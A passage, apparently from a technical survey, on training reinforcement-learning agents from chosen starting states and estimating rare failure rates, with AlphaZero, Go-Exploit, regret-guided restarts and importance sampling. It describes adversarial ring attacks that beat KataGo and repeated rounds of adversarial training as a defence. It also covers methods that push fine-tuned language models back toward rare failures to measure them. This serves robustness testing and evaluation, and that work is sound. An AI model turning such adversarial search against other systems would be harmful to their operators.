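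The final bound covers only the average error under $d$. A random sample of 2,951 states from the million positions has about a 74% chance of containing none of the 100 traps, and the bound can still hold. Sajed and colleagues let the tester choose the distribution, and drawing only from the traps would give a bound on the error there. In the driver's case, putting all the weight on the jam reduces the check to a single simulated attempt at pushing on, which returns −5,000.

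## Training from chosen starting states

A simulator that can start a run in the jam to check a value can also train the driver from there. Game programs can do the same, because they have the rules built in and can set up any position. AlphaZero instead starts every training game from the normal opening position. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) explain in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* why this makes deep and unusual positions rare in training. Many games end before they reach a deep position, and AlphaZero picks moves at random only near the start of a game, so late in the game it trains on little besides the results of its own preferred play.

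Sutton and Barto use the term "search control" for choosing the states and actions from which simulated experience begins. Search control can make a rare state common in training, provided that a person or an algorithm identifies the state.

### How starting states change the objective

Choosing where runs start changes how much each state counts in the error that training minimises. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, write the new objective, which they credit to Tavakoli and colleagues, as

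$$L(w) = \sum_s \rho(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl(q_\pi(s,a) - \hat{q}(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

Here $q_\pi$ is the true value of an action, $\hat{q}$ is the network's estimate with weights $w$, and the restart distribution $\rho(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in state $s$. This is the mean squared value error with $\rho$ replacing the visitation distribution and action values replacing state values. The formula includes only the starting states, although each run also trains the network on the states it passes through later.

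In the two-road example, a driver who always starts at home and takes the short road makes about one in a thousand decisions in the jam. If half of the training trips start in the jam, the driver makes half of all decisions there. Suppose the driver normally waits but makes one decision in twenty at random. The driver then tries pushing on about once in 80 trips, instead of once in 40,000.

These restarts don't distort the value of the short road, because trips from home still meet a jam with probability 0.001. The method therefore needs no importance weights. But a network that can't fit every state may become less accurate on ordinary traffic, because it now counts for half as much in training.

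### Go-Exploit: starting from an archive

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions. With probability $\lambda$ a training game starts from the normal opening, and otherwise it starts from a position drawn uniformly from the archive. The program then plays as AlphaZero would, with random choices over the first few moves, so some of its exploration takes place deep in the game. One version of the archive stores positions from games the program has played, and another stores positions from its search trees, which include moves it searched but never played.

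They tested four variants in Connect Four and in Go on a 9 × 9 board, with 30 training runs each. By the end of training, the variants scored 59% to 64% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64% to 67% in Go. The variants also predicted results better. The table gives the average squared difference between the network's value for a position and the result of play from it. The positions come from new games that started from the normal opening position, and from the searches during those games.

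| Program | Connect Four, played | Connect Four, searched | Go, played | Go, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Go-Exploit (range over four variants) | 0.151–0.170 | 0.108–0.136 | 0.214–0.241 | 0.165–0.179 |

Go-Exploit was more accurate even on games from the normal opening, where AlphaZero had done all its training. This may be because Go-Exploit's training covered a wider range of positions, or because it finished more games for the same amount of training data, since games that start from later positions are shorter. In Connect Four, it finished over 323 games per training step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero, and each finished game supplies one independent result to learn from. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. The errors are also measured relative to each program's own play, so they don't show how close the values are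 to those under perfect play.

Sampling uniformly from Go-Exploit's archive still gives rare positions few restarts, because the archive can hold many copies of the same position and common positions are therefore chosen more often. A trap that makes up one in a million archive entries gets only one in a million restarts. Go-Exploit mainly changes the balance between early and late positions. It visited more distinct positions than AlphaZero deep in the game and fewer near the start.

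### Regret-Guided Search Control: starting from mistakes

As a program improves, a uniform draw increasingly picks positions that it already plays well. Tsai and colleagues instead favour positions where the program's evaluation disagreed with the result. They call this disagreement regret. For a position $s_t$ in a game that ends at $s_T$ with result $z$, it is

$$R(s_t) = \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\bigl(V(s_i) - z\bigr)^2$$

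where $V(s_i)$ is the value that the search gave to the move played at $s_i$. Suppose a program has ten moves left to evaluate, values the first eight at 0.99 and the last two at −1, and loses, so that $z = -1$. The regret is $8 \times 1.99^2 / 10$, or about 3.2, when the largest possible average is 4. Losses to the ring attack on KataGo follow this pattern, with high confidence until just before the capture. Regret is therefore well suited to finding confident mistakes, as long as the game exposes them.

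It can also be high when there is nothing left to learn. If a position gives both sides an even chance under the program's own play, the correct value is 0, but every game ends in 1 or −1, so the squared difference is always 1. Prioritised replay has the same problem with traffic jams that the driver already values correctly.

The program can compute regret only for positions in finished games. To find candidates in its search trees as well, it needs a prediction, and predicting regret directly is hard because almost every position has a regret near zero. Regret is also a moving target, since it falls once training revisits a position. Tsai and colleagues therefore train a network to rank positions. The network gives each position a score $\gamma_s$, and the scores become probabilities:

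$$\rho(s \mid S) = \frac{e^{\gamma_s}}{\sum_{s' \in S} e^{\gamma_{s'}}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \sum_{s \in S} \rho(s \mid S)\,e^{R(s)}$$

Suppose one of 200 positions has a regret of 3 and the rest have none. If the network scores them all equally, the loss is about −0.09. If it puts nearly all the probability on the position with regret, the loss approaches −3. The network can do this without predicting the number 3, because only the ranking has to be right. In tests on positions with known regret, the ranking network picked out higher-regret positions than a network that predicted regret directly.

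The highest-ranked position from each game is a candidate for a small buffer, which held 100 positions in the main experiments. The program uses the position's actual regret if it occurred in the game, or an estimate from a separate network output if it appeared only in the search. When the buffer is full, the program adds a new position only if its regret exceeds the lowest regret in the buffer.

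Half of the training games start from the empty board and half from the buffer. The probability of choosing position $s_i$ from the buffer is

$$P(s_i) = \frac{R(s_i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j R(s_j)^{1/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the setting that worked best, this raises each regret to the tenth power. A position with a regret of 1 is then about nine times as likely to be chosen as one with a regret of 0.8. If all 100 positions had the same regret, each would start one training game in 200. For a position that normally occurs once in a million games, that is a 5,000-fold increase.

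After each replay, the program averages the stored regret with the new one:

$$R_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,R$$

Tsai and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and describe the average as a way to stop regret from falling abruptly. The priority still falls very fast because the stored value is raised to the tenth power. One game with no regret halves the stored value, which makes the position 1,024 times less likely to be chosen relative to the others. This frees training games for other mistakes, but a single lucky game can make the program rarely train from a position it hasn't mastered.

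### What the restarts improved

Tsai and colleagues compared their method with AlphaZero and Go-Exploit in three games, giving each method the same number of training positions. They measured the gains on the Elo rating scale, where a 77-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 61%.

| Game | Gain over AlphaZero | Gain over Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 × 9 | 76 | 96 |
| Othello, 10 × 10 | 70 | 50 |
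| Hex, 11 × 11 | 84 | 122 |
| Average | 77 | 89 |

Each experiment was repeated only twice. Each round of training took about 25% longer than AlphaZero's with the small networks in this test, but only 3% longer with a larger network. Starting more games from the buffer did not always help, as play in Hex became unstable late in training when 90% of games started that way.

A second experiment is more relevant to rare mistakes. It began with a strong 9 × 9 Go program that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network with the same number of blocks. After 40 more rounds of training with regret-guided restarts, the program won 78.2%. After the same amount of extra training, AlphaZero won 70.2% and Go-Exploit won 69.2%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement took about 100 GPU-hours of training, compared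 with 1,060 for the original program.

The average regret of the stored positions also fell between entering the buffer and leaving it, from 0.655 to 0.296 in Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex. Part of this fall would happen without any learning, because the buffer selects positions with high regret, and some of that regret was due to bad luck.

Individual positions give better evidence of learning. In one Go position, White can win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones. White's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds. It also rose from 47% to 85% in a different position with the same pattern, so the network had learned more than the answer to one position. Tsai and colleagues chose these examples and did not measure how often what the network learns from one position applies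 to others.

### Restarts compared with prioritised sweeping

Regret-guided restarts and prioritised sweeping both direct computation to a few states and move on once those states stop producing surprises. Prioritised sweeping responds to changes in stored values, so it leaves the learner's estimate of +5 for pushing on unchanged. Regret-guided restarts respond instead to the difference between a stored value and the result. One simulated trip that starts in the jam and pushes on returns −5,000, and the squared difference from +5 is about 25 million.

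Prioritised sweeping spreads a correction better than a game program does, because it updates the state's predecessors directly, while a game program has to reach the corrected position again by playing or searching from earlier ones. Some methods deliberately train backwards from later positions. Tsai and colleagues describe work by Björnsson in which training games start from late positions and the starting point gradually moves towards the opening, much as prioritised sweeping works backwards through a corridor from the reward.

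Neither method can select a state it has never encountered. A position enters the regret buffer only if it appears in a game or a search tree. Including search trees widens the choice, but a search guided by the policy also rarely explores moves to which the policy gives low probability.

Self-play adds another obstacle because both sides use the same network and so share its errors. When the network misjudges a lost position, the game's result can match the wrong value, as in Kong and colleagues' Connect Four games, and regret stays low. Similarly, a ring of stones would produce almost no regret if neither copy of KataGo moved to capture it.

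Varying the starting positions was not enough to prevent this. As Trudeau and Bowling describe, KataGo already began its training games with moves sampled from its policy and sometimes branched off from its earlier games. Those variations still depended on which moves KataGo rated as plausible, and Wang and colleagues found the ring only by training a separate opponent.

### Making a rare event common in simulation

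If a designer already knows which event is missing from the data, the simulator can produce it more often. Frank and colleagues do this for events that happen independently of the agent's actions. They write the chance of reaching the next state as

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,f(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,g(s' \mid s)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the true probability of the rare event, $f$ describes what happens normally and $g$ describes what happens in the event. The simulator replaces $\varepsilon$ with a larger probability $\hat{\varepsilon}$. Unlike a restart, this gives a false picture of how often the event follows an ordinary state, so each update needs an importance weight:

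$$w = \begin{cases}\varepsilon/\hat{\varepsilon} & \text{if the event happens}\\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat{\varepsilon}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The learner multiplies its usual target, $r + \gamma V(s')$, by $w$.

Consider a driver who always takes the short road and pushes on in jams, a plan worth 4.99. If the simulator produces a jam on half the trips, the plain average return is −2,495, which is far too low. The weights are $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ for a trip with a jam and $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$ for an ordinary one. The corrected average is

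$$0.5 \times 0.002 \times (-5{,}000) + 0.5 \times 1.998 \times 10 = -5 + 9.99 = 4.99$$

The estimate is right on average and also varies much less. With jams at their natural frequency, the returns have a standard deviation of about 158, so the driver needs about 25,000 trips for a standard error of 1. With jams on half the trips, the weighted returns are −10 and 19.98, their standard deviation is 15, and 225 trips give the same standard error. A standard error of 1 is easily small enough to show that the long road, worth 8, is better.

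Frank and colleagues also choose the simulated probability automatically. Their algorithm starts at one half and keeps running estimates of how much the rare event and the normal outcomes contribute to the state's value, $T$ and $U$. It then sets

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

within fixed limits, so that neither kind of outcome disappears. For the driver who pushes on, $T = 0.001 \times (-5{,}000) = -5$ and $U = 0.999 \times 10 = 9.99$. The simulator should therefore produce a jam on about one trip in three, which reduces the number of trips needed to about 200.

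For a driver who waits in jams, $T$ is only −0.01, and the formula gives 0.001, the natural frequency of jams. The simulator therefore stops providing extra practice in jams once the driver handles them well, unless the designer sets a higher minimum. Without that minimum, the driver has little protection if later training damages what it learned about jams.

On small random problems with an event probability of 0.001, the algorithm was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though the ordinary method got 2,300 simulated steps for each step of the new one. It did almost as well as an earlier algorithm that is given every transition probability and can change all of them. Frank and colleagues then estimated the value of a policy that builds a telecommunications network between ten cities. The true failure rate of each link was about once every four years. The algorithm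 raised this rate to about once every 54 days, and its estimates settled quickly, while those from ordinary temporal-difference learning varied a lot and took much longer to reach the same value.

With a linear value function, the method provably converges to the same estimates as ordinary temporal-difference learning. The correction therefore cancels the extra weight on rare events, as it does in prioritised replay, and a function that is too simple to fit the jam will still fit it poorly.

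The method also needs the true probability. If jams happen on one trip in 1,000 but the designer enters one in 10,000, the corrected value of the short road is about 9.50 instead of 4.99, so the short road wrongly looks better than the long one. Frank and colleagues only evaluate a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) applies the same weights to Q-learning, which also learns which actions to choose. It does this in edge-computing systems where the rare events are failures. Both methods require the designer to name the rare event in advance.

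### KataGo's defence against the ring attack

The ring attack gave KataGo's developer a specific failure to fix and example positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes the defence that followed. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written ring positions. The developer then added further configurations found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

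Tseng and colleagues report that the original adversary no longer won any games against the resulting networks. But Wang and colleagues continued training that adversary against a defended network, and Tseng and colleagues later did the same with newer networks. The table shows how often the retrained adversaries won with a ring attack.

| KataGo network | Ring positions in training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
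|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | no | 97% | not given |
| May 2023 | yes | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | yes | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | yes | 75% | 56% |

The percentages show that KataGo still had the weakness after a year and a half of practice on ring positions. They are not evidence that it became easier to beat after May 2023, because each row has a different adversary with a different amount of training. The adversary in the last row needed 293 GPU-days of further training, and its whole training history used 9% as much computing power as KataGo's.

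In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the starting set. The ring adversary that had won 65% of games against the December network won only 3% against the May network. The other attack, which used no ring, led KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. At 512 visits, this attack went from succeeding in 91% of games to succeeding in none of 200. But a newly trained ring adversary won 75% of its games against the May network, as the table's last row shows.

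### Repairing known positions and repairing the weakness

To try to cover more of the possible attacks, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because the games against them stayed in its training data.

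Even so, the last adversary won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two more adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate networks, won 81% and 91% at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence therefore made some attacks much less effective when KataGo had time to search, but the benefit depends on which attack the opponent finds.

At 65,536 visits, the remaining defence, a vision transformer trained from scratch, lost 78% of its games to an adversary retrained against it. None of the three defences withstood new adversaries.

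Nearly all of the successful attacks still used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and especially the small group of stones inside it. A person who understands one of these attacks can stop the others in the same way, usually by capturing the inner group first. KataGo's network did not reliably apply what it had learned from one attack to the others. Training from ring positions gave it many examples of those positions, but its value estimates for other variants still depended on how it generalised. A test that uses only the positions from training will therefore overstate how much of the weakness is gone.

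The seki example from Tsai and colleagues shows that practice on one position can improve results on another. But they tested one related position that they had picked themselves, whereas an adversary searches for a variant where the practice doesn't help. They also measured success against ordinary KataGo play, so the gain from 69.3% to 78.2% doesn't show how their program would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

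Heavier training on attacks can also reduce ordinary strength. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the one that had gone through nine rounds of defence. Some of that drop in strength may have other causes, because Tseng and colleagues trained with only one set of scoring rules and switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play. But their preliminary tests point to a trade-off. General strength often fell sharply when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data, and the network learned the defence more slowly when self-play supplied 95% or more, so they settled on about 90%. KataGo's developer, who was less willing to give up ordinary strength, devoted well under 1% of games to the problem.

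Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole weakness. The main obstacle is finding those attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for training KataGo to resist them.

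## Estimating how often a planner fails when failures are rare

Developers can estimate how often a system will fail in ordinary use even when they can't be sure they have found every attack. TheSIMPLEST way is to run the system many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, this can take more runs than training did. Some methods need far fewer runs, but they depend on predicting where the failures are.

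### Average return

Suppose a tester compares two drivers on 100 simulated trips each along the short road. One driver waits in jams and the other pushes on. The chance of meeting no jam in 100 trips is $0.999^{100}$, or 90.5%, and a driver who meets none has an average return of exactly 10. If the driver who pushes on meets one jam, the average drops to −40.1. That driver's true average is 4.99, but no set of 100 trips can give an average close to it. The tester needs 2,995 trips for a 95% chance of meeting at least one jam.

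Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, explain the problem using the range of possible returns. If returns span a range of $a$, a standard inequality guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that the true average is less than $\epsilon$ below the measured one, provided the number of trials is at least

$$n = \frac{a^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

Returns for the driver who waits run from −10 to 10, so about 600 trips give an accuracy of 1 with 95% confidence. Returns for the driver who pushes on span a range of 5,010, and the formula gives about 38 million trips. This driver needs far fewer, because the formula allows for the worst case, but the tester can't learn that from the results until the first accident.

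### The 3/n rule

Counting failures gives a clearer answer than averaging returns. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ successes, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

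Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They credit the rule to Hanley and state it for samples of more than 30 cases.

After 100 trips without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3%, which is 30 times the true rate for the driver who pushes on. If the penalty for an accident is 5,000, the short road is better than the long one only when the accident rate is below about 0.0004. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 7,500 trips without an accident. The driver who pushes on has a 0.06% chance of completing that many trips without one.

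The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that testing and use have the same distribution of situations. If the driver who pushes on completes 1,000 test trips without meeting a jam, the upper bound on the accident rate is 0.3%. If roadworks later cause a jam on one trip in twenty, the accident rate rises to 5%, even though the bound was correct for the road as tested. An opponent who chooses the positions, as in the ring attack on KataGo, can raise the failure rate much further.

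*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the rule to software agents that ask a human for approval before they act. Ten approvals without a problem don't rule out a high failure rate, since an agent that fails a quarter of the time has a 5.6% chance of achieving that. The paper also warns that these trials are not independent, and that they measure the failure rate with human review, while the operator needs the rate without it. Even at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, which takes about 600 clean trials to establish as an upper bound, 1,000 actions have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure.

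### Importance sampling

A tester can estimate a failure rate from fewer trials by running a larger share of them in dangerous conditions and correcting for this afterwards. Frank and colleagues used the same correction to learn values from a simulator with extra jams.

Let $d(x)$ be the probability of starting condition $x$ in use, and $f(x)$ the probability that the agent fails from it. The failure rate is $p = \sum_x d(x) f(x)$. The tester draws conditions from a different distribution $q(x)$, called the proposal, and computes

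$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{d(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if trial $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The weight cancels the extra sampling, so the expected result is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{d(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x d(x)\,f(x) = p$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as the proposal gives a positive probability to every condition that can occur and lead to failure.

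An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose jams and flooded underpasses each occur on one trip in 1,000, and the driver has an accident whenever either occurs. The true failure rate is 0.002. The tester knows about jams and uses a proposal that puts one on half of the trips, but it includes a flood on only one trip in 100,000.

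No flood occurs in 99% of batches of 1,000 trips. In these batches, about 500 trips end in a jam, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is about 0.001, half the true rate. Its measured standard error is only 0.00003, so it looks precise. In the other 1% of batches, usually one flood occurs, with a weight of 100, and the estimate is about 0.101. These rare, large overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the estimate is correct on average.

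If the driver learns to wait in jams but still drives into floods, the true failure rate is 0.001 and 99% of batches give an estimate of zero. Ordinary random testing would do better, since 1,000 random trips have a 63% chance of including a flood.

### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

Choosing a good proposal requires some idea of where the agent fails, so Uesato and colleagues train a network, the failure predictor, to estimate $f(x)$. But a good agent provides almost no failures to learn from. After training for about 300,000 episodes, their humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so running it for another 300,000 would produce only about three failures.

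The failure predictor instead learns from failures earlier in the agent's training, when the agent was weaker. Each example records the starting condition, how far the agent's training had progressed, how much random noise its actions contained and whether it failed. The data excludes the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very often. The predictor can learn which conditions are difficult from the weaker agents, which fail more often, and use this to predict the finished agent's failures. This requires no new episodes because the agent's training has already produced the data.

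They tested this on two simulated tasks. In the driving task, the starting condition is the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. In the humanoid task, the starting condition is a standing pose, and falling counts as a failure.

To find a failure, the program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats until the agent fails. The comparison methods were random testing and replaying the conditions in which the agent failed during training. The table gives the expected number of episodes to find one failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

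| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | none found | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Random testing of the humanoid would take about 77 hours to find a failure, compared with 6 minutes for the predictor plus 70 minutes to train it. Each of the 33 episodes requires scoring 10,000 poses, but this takes little time because the agent doesn't run. When the program scored 100,000 poses per episode, the median fell from 33 episodes to 11. Replaying old failures can miss every remaining one, because an agent may learn to handle the conditions it trained on and still fail in others.

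Estimating the failure rate requires a proposal that covers all the failures. The variance of the estimate depends on $\sum_x d(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, which is smallest when

$$q(x) \propto d(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

A condition in which the agent fails one time in 100 therefore gets a tenth as many trials as an equally common condition in which it always fails, instead of a hundredth as many. To sample from this proposal, the program draws a condition $x$ from the usual distribution and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{\hat{f}(x)}$, where $\hat{f}(x)$ is the predictor's estimate of the failure probability.

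Uesato and colleagues counted how many episodes each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

They checked this by repeating each estimate many times and comparing the results with separate counts from 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. For the humanoid, the predictor made estimation 34 times more efficient, compared with 3,100 times for finding a single failure.

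They also used the method to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50, so a tester relying on it could only choose among those 36 at random. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the random choice. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would not have worked well either.

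### When the predictor is wrong

Uesato and colleagues note that the failure predictor is a value function. It estimates the undiscounted return of an adversary that gets a reward of 1 when the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Like the agent's own value function, it can therefore give confident but wrong estimates on rarely visited states.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) reports this problem in a similar value function, which estimates whether a humanoid robot can still recover from its current state. When the network learned only from backups, it was too optimistic overall, which the paper attributes to states the data didn't cover. Adding the results of simulated runs as training targets made the estimates more accurate and training more stable.

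Some conclusions hold however bad the predictor is. Any failure the search finds is a real failure of the agent in that simulator, because the agent ran and failed. If the predictions are all off by the same factor, the error has no effect, because it changes neither the ranking of conditions nor the proposal. Overestimating the danger of a condition wastes trials but doesn't bias the estimated failure rate. Underestimating it doesn't bias the estimate either, as long as the proposal can still sample that condition.

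An underestimate does undermine any conclusion based on seeing few or no failures. Suppose all the earlier versions of a driver crashed in jams and none met a flood. A predictor trained on them could easily produce a proposal with a flood in only one of every 100,000 trips. If the finished driver waits in jams, the tester will usually see no failures. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because the trials don't follow the distribution of trips the driver meets in use.

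The same error can mislead a tester who is choosing between agents. An agent that fails in new ways can get an estimated failure rate of zero and look like the safest choice, while one that fails in the same ways as its predecessors gets a realistic estimate.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier agents. *BlinkMimic* (2026), which describes a system that trains humanoid robots to copy recorded movements, gives a reason to expect some difference. During training, the robot's actions contain noise and the simulator's conditions vary at random, so the failures differ from those of the finished policy. Some parts of a movement fail only under deployment conditions, so they get no extra practice if practice is based on failure counts from training. The system therefore also runs the policy intended for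 deployment in a separate simulator and counts its failures there.

Uesato and colleagues argue that the predictor covered the failures well in their tests, because badly undersampled failures would have made the estimates vary enormously. The comparison with millions of random episodes supports this, but a tester with only one batch can't use the same argument, since a batch with no floods shows no unusual variation. Their criterion is also loose, because an estimate can miss up to two-thirds of the failure probability and still be within a factor of three of the true value.

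They suggest running random testing alongside the predictor and using the random result if it contains several failures. This never takes more than twice as many episodes as random testing alone. A related remedy is to mix the two distributions:

$$q(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_f(x) + \varepsilon\,d(x)$$

where $q_f$ is the proposal based on the predictor. No weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a flood occurs on at least one trip in 2,000, so a batch of 1,000 trips has at least a 39% chance of including one. The tester can also apply the 3/n rule to the half of the trips drawn from $d$, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the predictor. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture to keep the weights bounded when it certifies a failure probability over a set of starting states.

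### Checks on newer methods

Newer methods build better proposals, and the most useful tests compare their estimates with a large direct count of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a method that chooses a disturbance, such as a push on a pendulum or a change in a pedestrian's speed, at every time step according to the current state, instead of choosing only the starting condition. The paper reports tests on four systems with failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000. It compares ten estimates from each method, with 50,000 samples per estimate, against a count from 10 million random runs.

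The new method's average absolute error was between 6% and 18%, while random sampling's was between 28% and 81%. On the pendulum, the reference count is based on only about 200 failures and has a standard error of about 7%, so the new method's average error of −4% is indistinguishable from zero.

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. An older method, which ignores the current state when it chooses disturbances, learned to push in only one direction and missed about half of the failures. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only five percentage points over the ten repetitions. As in the flood problem, the repetitions agreed closely on a wrong answer. Most of the controllers in these tests followed fixed rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about learned ones.

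In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a failure score on the results of a learned controller's current policy, then use it to choose situations for further training. They describe the score as a ranking, not a calibrated probability, and also include some scenarios chosen without it. The weighted failure rate fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 11.15% to 3.72% for a physical arm that picks up a banana.

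The figures for the arm are very uncertain because they come from 50 trials with unequal weights. He and colleagues calculate an effective sample size of 12.44, meaning that the trials carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Even if all 12 had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 22%. The three other sets of tasks had failure rates high enough to count directly.

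Researchers have made more extensive checks on language models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also use less reliable versions of a system to learn about a reliable one. They start with a model before and after training that made some coding error rare. They measure how that training changed the model's probabilities at each token, then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction until the error is common enough to count. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift, where −1 gives the later version, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values shift the probabilities past those of the earlier version.

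From a single batch at $\alpha^*$, they measure the failure rate $\hat{P}_*$ and the slope $\hat{s}$ of its logarithm. They get the slope by averaging, over the failed outputs, how fast the logarithm of each output's probability changes with $\alpha$. They then extrapolate back to a target level $\beta$:

$$\hat{P}(\beta) = \hat{P}_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat{s}}$$

In one example, 124 of 1,024 outputs (0.121) failed at $\alpha^* = 4.5$. If the slope were 1.6, the estimated failure rate for the later version would be $0.121 \times e^{-8.8}$, or about 2 in 100,000.

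Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of an independent direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same batches. The table gives five of their twelve results on longer programs. Coverage is the share of failures in the direct count whose program also appeared among the batch's failures. An estimate of 1 matches the direct count exactly.

| Coverage | Failures per 10,000, direct count | Importance sampling ÷ count | Extrapolation ÷ count |
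|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 39 | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 100% | 72 | 0.94 | 1.21 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, with a 95% interval of only 0.8% to 2%. In the second, one unusual failure with a large weight pushed the estimate to 11 times the count. Extrapolation did better when coverage was low because it doesn't need to sample the same failures, but it assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line over the whole extrapolated range. The fourth row shows how far off its estimate can be. A tester can't use coverage to decide which estimate to trust, because calculating coverage requires the direct count that the estimates are meant to replace.

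These checks also cover only failures common enough to count directly. Reichherzer and colleagues used only cases with at least five failures in the direct count, and the rarest had a rate of a few in 100,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by changing a language model's weights. They test it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using independently estimated reference probabilities. At one in a billion, a billion direct samples would contain about one event on average, so the references for the rarest events probably come from another indirect method, which may itself miss some cases.

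## Finding the states where a planner fails

A failure rate measures how often a planner fails, but to repair it, developers need to know which states it fails in. Finding those states requires proposing states to test and judging whether the planner's decision in each one was wrong. Software testers call whatever does the judging a test oracle. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that lands a spaceship. The test starts the spaceship at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

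Either job can fail while the other works. A perfect oracle finds nothing in 100 ordinary trips if none of them runs into a jam. If a tester starts every trip in a jam but the oracle only reports that the driver lost 10, the tester learns little, because losing 10 may have been the best possible result.

### Why the planner's own values are a poor guide

A planner's value estimates alone can't show which states it has misjudged, so testing the states it values lowest is not a reliable way to find them. If those low estimates are right, the planner probably avoids those states or handles them well.

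Searching for states with low predicted values can turn up bad outcomes without revealing the planner's mistakes. Suppose the driver sometimes has to cross an icy bridge, which is worth −50 even with perfect driving, and the planner values it correctly. Because the planner values the jam at +5, the search would test the bridge first and find a bad result but no mistake. With KataGo, the same search would have tested the ring positions last, because KataGo estimated its chance of winning them at over 99%.

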